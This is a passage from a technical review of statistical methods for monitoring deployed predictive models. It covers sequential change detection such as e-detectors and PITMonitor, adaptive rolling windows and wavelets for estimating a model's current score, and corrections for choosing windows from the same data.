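After deployment, the expected score may change from one case to the next. For this situation, Podkopaev and Ramdas define the target score as the average of the expected scores over all cases since monitoring began, and use a different confidence sequence that allows the expected score to vary. In a simulation where one class grew in steps from 25% to 85% of the cases, the method consistently detected the increase in average error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the approach to records with few known outcomes.

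The weakness of a running average is that it responds more slowly the longer the model has been in use. Suppose the expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first 10,000 outcomes and then jumps to 0.25. After k more outcomes, the average has risen by

0.16k / (10,000 + k).

This reaches 0.02 only when k is about 1,430. After 100,000 good outcomes, k would have to be about 14,300. An alarm would need a larger k in both cases, because the lower confidence bound on the average must also exceed the tolerance.

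Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to the statistician Gary Lorden in 1971. The operator begins a new test at every outcome, keeps the old tests running, and raises an alarm as soon as any of them detects a harmful change. The test that begins at the changepoint uses only outcomes from the new regime, so the 10,000 good outcomes before it can't dilute its average. In the example, if the operator knows the old expected score and sets the tolerance at 0.02, a gambler with the best possible stake would need about 65 outcomes to multiply the starting money by 1,000. A gambler who had to learn the stake would need somewhat more, but far fewer than 1,430.

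Restarting weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined tests may well raise one eventually, but their average run length (the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed) is at least 1/δ.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) combine the tests more efficiently by adding up the gamblers' money. A new gambler joins with one unit at each outcome, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is never more than the number of outcomes so far. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches 1,000, the average number of outcomes before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000. When the bets are likelihood ratios, using the richest gambler's money instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM.

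Shin and colleagues' method also works when nobody can specify the distribution of the data. Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that lost by more than a point on average in 2010–11. Shin and colleagues assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and tried to detect when the team's average margin had become meaningfully positive. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

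*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) gives a version that uses confidence sequences directly. The operator starts a new confidence sequence at every outcome and raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all of them, because an average that had not changed would usually lie inside them all.

### PITMonitor

Scores summarize errors in a single number, which can hide some kinds of miscalibration. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposed PITMonitor, which checks for any change in a model's calibration and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

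The method starts from the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a model that forecasts a whole distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the PIT is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual one. If the actual temperature is at the 80th percentile of the forecast, the PIT is 0.8. The PITs of a calibrated model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 and 1 indicate overconfidence, and too many on one side indicate bias.

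A yes-or-no outcome has no such percentile, but an analyst can draw one at random from a range set by the forecast and the outcome. For a forecast of 10%, the analyst draws a number between 0 and 0.9 for a non-event and between 0.9 and 1 for an event. In the running example, the share of PITs above 0.9 would rise from 10% to 30% at the changepoint.

PITMonitor does not require the PITs to be evenly spread, only that their distribution stay the same. It proceeds in four steps:

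1. It ranks each new PIT among all PITs so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Dividing by the number of PITs, with a small random adjustment, gives a number p that is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. It bets on where p will fall. Farran divides the range into 100 bins and spreads the stake according to how often earlier values fell into each bin. If the new value falls into a bin with 2% of the stake, the money doubles, because an even spread would put 1% there.
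3. It runs a separate bet from every possible starting time t, giving each an initial share of 1/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to one unit. For a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, the alarm comes when the total reaches 20.
4. After an alarm, it estimates the changepoint. For every possible date, it compares how well an uneven and an even distribution explain the values of p from then on, and picks the date with the strongest evidence for an uneven one.

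The third step differs from Shin and colleagues' method only in that all the bets share a single unit of money. This keeps the expected total at or below one, so the stricter guarantee holds.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from a widely used software library. A neural network forecast the values of a simulated quantity. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 from when it began. In one version, the change was abrupt and affected the whole input space. In another, it began in a small part of the input space and expanded in three steps. The table shows five of the eight methods.

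| Method | Early alarm | Abrupt: detected | Abrupt: mean delay | Local: detected | Local: mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 96.2% | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 99.1% | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 | 52.5% | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 | 22.0% | 2,050 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 | 0.4% | 70 |

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's. HDDM_A and DDM monitor the error rate for increases, and Page-Hinkley is related to CUSUM.

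The detectors stop at their first alarm, so a run with an alarm before the change counts as a missed change. PITMonitor and ADWIN detected the change in every run without an early alarm, so the gap between their detection rates (96.2% and 99.1%) comes entirely from false alarms. ADWIN had fewer false alarms and shorter delays. It was also faster to detect a gradual change, with a mean delay of 27 cases against 189 for PITMonitor.

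ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate was measured on 2,500 cases of this particular stream, so it does not show that ADWIN would raise few false alarms over a longer period. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee covers only a single window, and the number of windows it compares grows as the stream continues. PITMonitor's 5% limit would still hold after a million cases, provided the PITs were independent and their distribution did not change.

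The comparison also puts the other detectors at a disadvantage, because Farran ran them all at the library's default settings. Page-Hinkley's false-alarm rate of 99.6% is mostly due to a badly chosen threshold. In Li's experiments, a version with a threshold set on 60 stable streams gave false alarms in 8% and 3% of cases, within the 10% that Li allowed. But this version was much less sensitive than an e-process. When Li replaced the grading model with a slightly more lenient one, Page-Hinkley detected the change in 8% of runs for chatbot answers and 40% for summaries, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process.

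*What Changed?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by also adjusting every detector until it raises no false alarms on a set of stable streams. The paper also tested an e-process, which raised no false alarms and was about 20% slower than the paper's main method.

PITMonitor's changepoint estimates had an average error of 1.2 cases after abrupt changes. The average error was 1,839 cases for the expanding local change, because the method tends to pick the largest step rather than the start of the change.

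The method also raises an alarm when calibration improves. If an operator corrected a biased model without restarting the monitor, the correction could trigger an alarm. PITMonitor does not determine whether calibration became better or worse, but the operator can check by comparing the PITs from before and after the estimated changepoint.

The method can also miss a change that comes after a long stable period. The bets then depend on so many old values that they adapt slowly. Meanwhile, the new PITs join the pool used for ranking, so further PITs from the new regime gradually stop looking unusual. If the evidence fades before the total reaches 20, the alarm may never go off.

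### Changes after a long stable period

A gambler who starts betting on a change on the first day loses money as long as nothing changes. In the running example, steady bets on a 30% rate lose an average of 0.116 in log-wealth per outcome while the true rate is 10%. After 1,000 such outcomes, the gambler would need about 760 outcomes at the new 30% rate to recover the losses.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this problem while still limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Its method compares each new value with a fixed reference sample, so data from the new regime cannot contaminate the comparison. Like PITMonitor, it divides one unit of money among bets with different starting times and holds each share in cash until its bet starts. But the shares shrink more slowly with later starting times than PITMonitor's do, roughly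 in proportion to 1/(t (ln t)²) for a bet starting at time t.

A bet that starts after 10,000 outcomes gets a share of about one part in 100 million under PITMonitor's rule, and about one part in 1.2 million under Liu and colleagues' rule. With the likelihood ratios from the running example, if the change came at that point, the bet would need about 140 outcomes to turn its share into 20 units under PITMonitor's rule, and about 110 under Liu and colleagues'. CUSUM, which has a weaker guarantee, would need about 45 whether the change came early or late.

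Some of that difference is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that when the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. Their method attains this rate, but the delay of a method that competes only with the best constant bet can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

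They tested the method on photographs by monitoring a classifier's uncertainty about each image. After 8,000 clean images, they switched to corrupted ones. With a reference sample of 1,000 images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method that also used a fixed reference sample. In a simulation with an abrupt change, the earlier method's median delay grew from 24 observations when the change came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 stable observations.

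The method needs no outcomes, so it can give an early warning, but an alarm means only that the inputs have changed. An operator with outcomes could monitor the PITs of a continuous forecast in the same way, using a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. The calculation is slow for long records because total computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations.

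A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm applies only until the first alarm. *What Changed?* notes that to keep a limit for the model's whole life, the operator must divide the permitted error among the monitoring periods between restarts. An operator with a total of 5% could use 2.5% until the first alarm, 1.25% until the second, and so on. The monitor would detect changes slightly more slowly after each restart, since the delay depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

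### Monitoring forecast errors

Many organizations forecast quantities such as demand with models that include trends, seasonal effects and other patterns. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, recommend monitoring the errors of these forecasts rather than the data. A good model has already accounted for the patterns, so the errors are simpler than the data and a change is easier to detect.

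One method first estimates the average error and its variability from a period of good performance. During monitoring, it adds up the new errors, subtracts the total expected from the earlier average, and raises an alarm if the result moves too far from any of its previous values. This detects bias. A second version uses squared errors to detect when errors have become larger or more variable. The simulations used thresholds chosen to make the probability of ever raising a false alarm about 5% in large samples.

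One example from Grundy and colleagues is the monthly proportion of emergency admissions in England related to gallstones. Researchers who studied the complete record had found that the trend changed in early 2017. Grundy and colleagues fitted a seasonal model to the data up to 2013, used its errors from 2013 to 2016 as the reference, and then monitored the errors month by month. Monitoring the squared errors raised an alarm two months after the change, while monitoring the plain errors took four months. A method that fitted a new seasonal model after each possible changepoint would have needed at least 24 months of new data.

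In another example, the researchers had only the forecast errors for parcels at one Royal Mail delivery office, not the forecasts or the parcel numbers. Both versions gave an alarm on 2 December 2020, which the researchers interpret as the start of the Christmas peak. The example shows that the method works with errors alone, but not how quickly it responds, because the true start date is unknown.

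Some forecasting methods adapt to changes by themselves. Exponential smoothing, for example, moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest observation. After a jump in the average, its errors return to zero within a few steps, and a monitor of plain errors may not detect the jump. Grundy and colleagues consider missing the jump acceptable because the forecasts have recovered. These methods don't adapt to a change in variability in the same way, so their prediction intervals may become too narrow. A monitor of squared errors can detect this.

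For a yes-or-no forecast, the plain error is y − p and its square is the Brier score, so the two versions have the drawbacks described in the previous section. Squared errors also react to outcome uncertainty, and plain errors can cancel out. If plain errors cancel because the forecasts have become too extreme in both directions, PITs would reveal the change, because more of them would fall near 0 and 1.

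An alarm from any of these methods may also mean that the way outcomes are measured has changed. To check for this in graded output, Li keeps a fixed set of items that people have already graded and has the current grading model rescore them at regular intervals. These items never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the grading model. With 200 of these items and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected a switch to another version of the grading model in all 60 runs for chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 for summaries. It never reported the switch as a decline in the product.

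### False alarms and missed changes

In *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue that standard tests put too much emphasis on avoiding false alarms. They worked on forecasts for the Bank of England, where a model that has stopped working can lead to serious policy mistakes. A strict test has little chance of detecting a breakdown in a small sample, so they choose the significance level that best balances the harm from false alarms against the harm from leaving a breakdown undetected for too long. Brauer and colleagues use similar reasoning to suggest a 32% significance level for insurance prices.

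With CUSUM, an operator can do a rough version of this calculation. If b is the threshold, false alarms occur at most about once every e^b outcomes, and the delay after a real change is about b divided by the divergence D. Suppose a false alarm costs as much as leaving a wrong model in use for A outcomes, and real changes come every N outcomes on average. The cost per outcome is then about

A e^(−b) + b / (D N),

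which is lowest when e^b = A × D × N. If A is 20 and N is 20,000, the best average run length in the running example is about 61,000 outcomes. False alarms would then be about a third as common as real changes, with a delay of around 72 outcomes.

The answer is different for small changes. If the event rate rises from 10% to 15%, D is only 0.012. With the same costs, the best average run length would be about 4,900, or four false alarms for every real change, and the delay would still be nearly 700 outcomes. That supports Chiu and colleagues' argument. However, smaller changes usually do less harm per forecast, so false alarms matter more by comparison.

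An operator also needs software that can set a threshold to achieve the chosen false-alarm rate. Moen and colleagues reviewed the main packages for live changepoint detection and found that none could set a threshold for a chosen probability of ever raising a false alarm, and only one could set it for a chosen average run length. Their own package does both by simulation, or by resampling the operator's data when nobody can specify how stable data should behave. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm usually requires a threshold that rises as monitoring continues, while a constant threshold is often enough for a chosen average run length.

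## Choosing how much recent data to average when change is gradual

An operator often needs to know how well a model is doing now, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If conditions change gradually, the relevant data have no clear starting date, so the operator has to decide how far back to average. Including older outcomes gives a larger sample, but those outcomes reflect conditions that have since changed.

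### The trade-off between bias and noise

Suppose the model in the running example still forecasts 10% for every case, but the event rate climbs steadily from 10% to 30% over 10,000 cases instead of jumping. The expected Brier score climbs from 0.09 to 0.25, an increase of 0.000016 per case. The operator wants to estimate the final value, 0.25, from the average score over the latest k cases.

That average is too low, because the expected score was lower when the earlier cases came in. With steady drift, the bias is k/2 times the drift per case. The average also varies by chance. A single score has a standard deviation of about 0.37 near the end of the record, so the standard error is roughly 0.37/√k. The last column combines the bias and the standard error into the root mean squared error.

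| Cases averaged | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.001 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 300 | −0.002 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | −0.008 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 3,000 | −0.024 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | −0.080 | 0.003 | 0.080 |

The best window has about 1,000 cases. Averaging the whole record would give 0.17, which is precise but far too low. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two sources of error the cost of stale data and the cost of limited data.

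Now suppose the operator knows only that the expected score moves by at most D per case. Leaving out constants such as the standard deviation, the error is at most about

kD + 1/√k.

The slope of this sum in k is D − 1/(2k^(3/2)), which is zero when

k = (2D)^(−2/3).

The error is then about 1.9 × D^(1/3), and the best window is of order D^(−2/3). If the drift becomes eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error halves. In the example, the window formula (with the standard deviation put back in) gives about 500 cases rather than 1,000, because it treats every case in the window as being as out of date as the oldest.

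*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces the D^(1/3) rate to 1990s research on learning from drifting data and notes that no method can improve on it in general. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) derives a similar rule for prediction intervals. If a fixed amount of change is spread over T cases, D is proportional to 1/T and the best window is proportional to T^(2/3). A hospital with ten times as many patients as another, but the same drift per year, should therefore average about 4.6 times as many cases, which would cover less than half as much time.

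Operators rarely know D. In finance, many people simply pick a fixed window length. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) cites studies that use 250 or 500 days and others that use five or ten years.

### The adaptive rolling window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the data without knowing D. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, their main analysis requires a score with known limits, such as the Brier score. They divide the record into periods, such as days, and consider the latest day, the latest two days and so on back to the start. The method has four steps:

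1. For each window k, compute the average score m(k) and the standard deviation s(k) of the scores.
2. Compute a bound on the noise in that average, v(k) = s(k)√(2L/n) + 8ML/(3(n − 1)). Here n is the number of cases in the window, M is the range of the score (1 for the Brier score) and L = ln(2/δ′), where δ′ is a small error probability.
3. Compare the window with every shorter window i by computing |m(k) − m(i)| − v(k) − v(i). If this is positive, the averages differ by more than noise should explain. The largest such excess is the estimated bias b(k), which is zero if no excess is positive.
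4. Choose the window with the smallest b(k) + v(k) and report its average score.

If nothing has changed, b(k) is usually zero and v(k) shrinks as the window grows, so the method picks a long window. If the score has drifted, b(k) eventually rises and rules out the longest windows.

A window's true bias bound is the largest gap between today's expected score and that of any day in the window. If the operator sets δ′ to δ/(3t), where t is the number of periods, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method's error is at most three times the smallest sum of true bias bound and v(k) over all windows. That smallest sum is the error bound that someone who knew the drift could get by choosing the best window.

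The proof has two cases. If the chosen window is longer than the best one, the third step has compared them directly, so their averages can't be far apart. If the chosen window is shorter, its true bias bound is no larger than the best window's, and its noise bound must be fairly small, because otherwise the fourth step would have picked the best window.

This argument also applies to abrupt changes. If the score jumped some time ago and has been stable since, the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the error an analyst would achieve knowing the date of the jump. Unlike changepoint segmentation, which assumes stable stretches between cuts, this method does not assume that a changepoint exists.

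However, the constants and logarithmic factors matter a great deal in records of ordinary length. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts a day and its expected Brier score jumps from 0.09 to 0.25 after 100 days. Ten days later, an analyst who knew the date of the change would average the latest 1,000 cases, with a standard error of 0.012. For a 95% guarantee, the noise bound for those cases is 0.076. Ignoring chance variation, the method would average about 3,000 cases and give an estimate of 0.14, because the bias in that window is still within the noise bounds. After 100 days under the new conditions, the estimate would be about 0.215. Its error would have fallen from 0.11 to 0.035, about as fast as the analyst's standard error, but would still be about ten times the size of that standard error.

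Mazzetto and Upfal's earlier method needs far fewer comparisons. It starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window as long as the average over the doubled window stays close to the average over the current one. With 10,000 cases, it makes at most 13 comparisons, whereas comparing every window with every shorter one would take about 50 million. Its error bound has the same form. They designed the method for training models as well as estimating a single average.

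### Experiments on preprints and house prices

Han and colleagues tested their method on two real data sets. The first contained 118,883 machine-learning papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between March 2020 and December 2023. They estimated each week's share of deep-learning papers, which they identified by words such as "neural" in the abstract. They computed five candidate estimates by averaging the share over the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 weeks, using 15 papers a week. They then chose among the candidates using another five papers a week as validation data.

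The second data set contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023. Each month, the researchers trained ten models to predict the logarithm of the price, using two learning algorithms and five lengths of training data, and then used the validation data to choose one. House prices changed more abruptly than the mix of papers did.

The table compares the mean squared errors of the adaptive window with those of fixed windows of validation data. The errors for preprints are in thousandths, and those for Dubai are computed on the logarithm of the price.

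| Validation window | Preprints (weeks) | Dubai (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 (whole record) | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window avoided the worst results on both data sets, although its error on the preprints was about 40% higher than that of the best fixed window. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

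These experiments test the choice between models, not the accuracy of the estimated score. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) explains that the two tasks can need different amounts of data. In one of its simulations, the variance of the noise in the outcome rises from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps, while the best forecast stays the same. The old data remain useful for finding that forecast, but its average squared error over the whole record would be about 1.0, far below its current expected error of 2.72. An operator who tracks a raw score therefore needs a shorter window whenever outcome uncertainty drifts, even if the model stays correct.

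Han and colleagues also replaced the constants in their theorem, setting δ′ to 0.1 and M to 0. This removes the second part of the noise bound, so the guarantee does not cover their results. The method reacts faster with these settings. In the example of the jump ten days ago, it would average about 1,400 cases and report 0.20 instead of 0.14.

Li and colleagues set the threshold by resampling instead. They draw many random samples from each shorter window to estimate how much its average varies by chance, then pick the longest window whose average is compatible with those of all the shorter ones. With their suggested level of 90%, this would select about 1,100 cases in the same example and report about 0.24. Each comparison can wrongly reject a good window up to about 10% of the time, and there are many comparisons, so the method will often discard useful data in a stable period. In their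 simulations of financial risk forecasts, it often did better than an adaptive window with fixed constants, but not in every scenario.

### Exponential weighting and hard cuts

Exponential weighting lets the influence of old data fade gradually. After each new score, the operator updates the average:

new average = g × old average + (1 − g) × new score,

where g is slightly below 1. According to *Anytime Tail Averaging* (2019), the result has the same variance as an ordinary average over (1 + g)/(1 − g) cases. For g = 0.998, that is 999 cases. The average age of the data is also the same, 499 cases, so under steady drift the two methods have the same bias and the same noise.

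The exponential average and the 999-case window differ after a jump. Suppose the expected score rises suddenly by 0.16. After 500 cases, the exponential average is 0.059 too low and the window is 0.08 too low. After 999 cases, the window contains only new data and has no bias, while the exponential average is still 0.022 too low. *Anytime Tail Averaging* likewise suggests that a sliding window may be preferable when a fast change is followed by a more stable period.

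Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues recommend exponential weights for monitoring streams of data because they are faster to compute than sliding windows and don't require storing past scores. But the operator still has to choose g, which is as hard as choosing the length of a window.

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights on past observations that minimize a forecast's expected squared error. If the relationship changes continuously, the best weights are close to exponential. If it changes in jumps, the best weights are constant within each regime and differ only between regimes.

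In the running example, with an abrupt change and a long earlier record, the best estimate 20 cases after the change would still give the old average a weight of about 20%. The weight would fall to 5% after 100 cases and 0.5% after 1,000, when discarding the old data would barely reduce accuracy. This suggests using a hard cut when the change was large and abrupt, its date is known or easy to estimate, and a few hundred cases have followed it. For small or recent changes, some of the older data are still worth using.

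### Estimating the current score with wavelets

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of corrections instead of choosing a single window. In the simplest version, which uses Haar wavelets, the estimate for the latest day of an eight-day record starts from the average over all eight days. Adding half the difference between the average of the latest four days and the average of the four before them would turn this into the average of the latest four. A similar correction would narrow it to the latest two days, and another to the latest day alone.

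The method shrinks each correction towards zero by an amount that depends on the noise, and drops any that are too small. In a stable record, most corrections disappear and the estimate stays close to the overall average. Baby and colleagues prove that this version has the same guarantee as Mazzetto and Upfal's method, up to a logarithmic factor. Other wavelets can represent trends and curves with few corrections, so the method can use more old data without treating a trend as constant.

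They compared the methods on simulated records of 500 observations. One true signal jumped between 0 and 1, and the other was a smooth wave whose frequency varied. The table gives mean squared errors when the methods were not given the noise level. "Smoother wavelets" are the Daubechies wavelets the researchers call DB8.

| Signal | Noise | Adaptive window | Haar wavelets | Smoother wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
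| Jumps | Low | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.188 |
| Jumps | High | 0.211 | 0.289 | 0.307 |
| Smooth wave | Low | 0.384 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Smooth wave | High | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.129 |

Wavelets did far better on the smooth wave, while the adaptive window did better on the jumps when the noise was high. None of the methods did well on the jumps, since always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25. The adaptive window used the constants recommended by theory, which may explain some of its poor performance on the wave.

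With only 1% of the Dubai data available for validation, models selected using Haar wavelets had an error of 0.0722, against 0.0790 for those selected using the adaptive window. With 5%, the adaptive window was slightly better, at 0.0719 against 0.0736. Smoother wavelets did worse than Haar wavelets in both cases, probably because Dubai prices moved abruptly.

A disadvantage of wavelets for monitoring is that they produce an estimate without selecting a set of cases. With a window, an operator can also use the selected cases to check calibration, compare groups of patients or look for the cause of a bad score.

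### When old conditions return

All these methods favour recent data, which is inefficient when conditions recur. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not use seasonal patterns or trends, and suggest looking for ways to use older data.

Capponi and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used a version of the adaptive window to choose models to predict the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. From 1990 to 2016, the chosen models had a skill of 0.049 relative to a forecast of zero, compared with 0.043 for the best fixed validation window. Shorter fixed windows were not always better in recessions, as the best was 32 months in 1990, 128 months in 2001 and the whole record in the 2007–2009 crisis. The researchers suggest that a long window may include earlier crises that resemble the current one more than the preceding months do.

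Modelling recurring regimes explicitly does not necessarily improve forecasts. Capponi and colleagues also tried a model that switches between two market states, and its skill was −0.026, worse than always forecasting zero. They mainly blame its assumption that returns depend on the predictors in a fixed, linear way within each state.

An operator who knows the pattern can adapt Han and colleagues' method more simply. The proof requires each window to contain all the shorter ones, but the added periods need not be consecutive, as long as the operator fixes their order without looking at the scores. The children's hospital in Perth, where August is much busier than January, could start with the current August, then add the previous August, and then July.

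## How far a score from a data-chosen window can be trusted

The changepoint searches and adaptive windows in the preceding sections use outcomes, or scores computed from them, to decide which cases to average. This biases the average, since the method may have picked the window partly because its scores were high or low by chance. The bias is small after a large change and severe when nothing changed.

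### The worst of twenty windows

Suppose a model forecasts 10% for each of 2,000 cases and the true rate is 10% throughout. An operator divides the record into 20 windows of 100 cases and looks for the one with the worst score. Each case's Brier score has an expected value of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so a window's average has a standard error of 0.024. On average, the largest of 20 independent normal values lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The worst window should therefore score about 0.135, with almost 16 events instead of the expected ten, even though the true rate stayed the same.

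In a window chosen in advance, 16 or more events would be fairly good evidence of a change, since the probability of that many is only 4% if nothing has changed. But even then, the probability that at least one of 20 windows has that many is 56%. The next 100 cases will again have an expected score of 0.09, so any repair the operator makes in the meantime will seem to have worked.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulates an analyst who picks the largest of several noisy measurements and computes an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when the true values were all the same, 78% of the time when they differed moderately, and 89% of the time when they differed strongly.

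They also tested regression trees, which repeatedly split data where the averages differ most. Ordinary 90% intervals for the average in a selected region contained the true value 36% of the time when there was no signal and 91% when the signal was strong. A tree that splits only on time performs binary segmentation, so ordinary 90% intervals for a segment's average score can also contain the true value far less than 90% of the time.

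Selection also exaggerates real changes. Suppose the event rate rises from 10% to 15% after case 600 of a 1,000-case record, and the first 600 cases contain 60 events. The gain from a cut at 600 exceeds the penalty of 13.8 only if the last 400 cases contain at least 73 events, where 60 are expected. An analyst who finds that cut will report a rate of at least 18% for those 400 cases, when the true rate is 15%.

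An operator who compares a fixed set of windows can correct for their number. With 20 windows, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, and a window must then contain at least 20 events, which corresponds to a Brier score of at least 0.17, to count as evidence of a worse score. The correction works less well for changepoint searches, because a record of 1,000 cases contains about 500,000 possible windows, most of which overlap heavily.

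A correction that is valid overall can still mislead when the analyst selects the wrong candidate, which is when the correction matters most. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate's true value was four standard deviations above the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when chance had put the wrong candidate first. They therefore prefer methods whose guarantee holds for whichever candidate the analyst selects.

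### Choosing on one set of data and scoring on another

An operator can look for cuts in the odd-numbered cases and score the resulting segments on the even-numbered ones. If the cases are independent, luck in the odd-numbered cases doesn't affect the scores on the even-numbered ones, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. To grade the worst of 20 windows, the operator can pick it using half of the cases in each window and score it on the other half. In the example above, the expected score is then 0.09, the correct value.

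Odd-even splitting leaves less data both for finding the change and for scoring the forecasts. If the event rate rises from 10% to 30% after case 600, the operator has 200 cases instead of 400 for scoring the second segment, and the standard error of its Brier score rises from 0.018 to 0.026. The change is also harder to date, because an error of ten odd-numbered cases is an error of 20 cases in the full record. A change this large would still be easy to find, but smaller ones might not be. In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) found that odd-even splitting had limited ability to detect changes in their simulations because the search used only half the data.

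Splitting fails if the two halves have correlated random variation, as they would if odd and even entries for the same patient in the BEACON intensive care records went into different halves. The operator would have to keep all of a patient's entries in the same half.

Neufeld and colleagues also review data thinning, which splits each measurement into two independent, noisier ones. It requires a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution with known variance. It cannot split a single yes-or-no outcome. It can split a daily count of events, but this amounts to randomly dividing the day's cases into two groups, so it has no advantage over ordinary splitting.

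If a model is still in use, the operator can use past outcomes to choose where the window starts and then score only later outcomes. The search can then use the whole record, but the operator has to wait for new outcomes and hope that the regime lasts.

Another option is to cut on a different series, such as the inputs, the forecasts or the log of software versions, so that luck in the outcomes does not affect the cut. But this misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the running example every forecast is 10%, so a search of the forecasts would find no change. The series must also carry different information from the scores. Cutting on event rates and then reporting Brier scores does not help, because the average Brier score of a constant forecast depends only on the event rate.

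### Tests that allow for the search

Post-selection tests use all the data both to find the cuts and to test them, and correct the p-value for the search. Hyun, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms*, developed them for binary segmentation and several related methods. The test statistic is the difference between the averages on the two sides of a cut. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there was no change, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have made the same cuts.

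Suppose the averages differ by 2.5 standard errors, and the algorithm makes the cut whenever they differ by at least 2. An ordinary test gives p = 0.012. But we test the difference only if the algorithm made the cut, and chance alone produces a large enough difference 4.6% of the time. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.012/0.046, or about 0.27. If the difference were 6 standard errors, the corrected p-value would be less than one in ten million.

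Hyun and colleagues searched measurements along a human chromosome for places where the number of copies of the DNA changes, and their algorithm made two cuts. Examining the chromosomes had confirmed only the first. An ordinary t-test gave p = 0.0005 for the false cut, while two versions of the corrected test gave 0.050 and 0.027. Neither is significant at the 5% level after also correcting for testing two cuts. The true cut had a p-value below 0.00001 in every test.

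To make the calculation manageable, Hyun and colleagues counted only data sets in which the algorithm also made the cuts in the same order and direction. This discards information and weakens the test. Jewell and colleagues avoided this by shifting the data on the two sides of a cut up or down, which makes the jump larger or smaller, and calculating which jump sizes would still lead the algorithm to make the cut. In one of their examples, the averages on the two sides differed by 1, and binary segmentation would have made the same cut for any difference of at least 0.2.

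Their method also covers the penalized search from the section on finished records. It can, for example, compare only the 50 observations on each side of a cut, so a distant change does not affect the result. On another stretch of human DNA with 38 estimated changepoints, a test much like Hyun and colleagues' found 15 significant, while the less restrictive versions found 25 to 27.

The main weakness of these tests is that they leave almost no evidence for a cut that barely passed the search. In the record with 73 events in the last 400 cases, a test at a date known in advance would give p = 0.0002, but the post-selection p-value would be close to 1, because almost every jump large enough to beat the penalty would be at least as large as the observed one. Post-selection confidence intervals have the same problem, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected width of these intervals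 can be infinite.

Recent work reduces this problem by adding noise. The analyst searches a slightly noisy copy of the data for a cut, then tests that cut on the original data, accounting for how it was chosen. According to Neufeld and colleagues, very little noise is enough to make the intervals much narrower. The calculations are difficult, but *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) presents a sampling method for them. In a test on binary segmentation, with noise a tenth as large as that in the data, the p-values were close to uniform, as they should be when there is no change.

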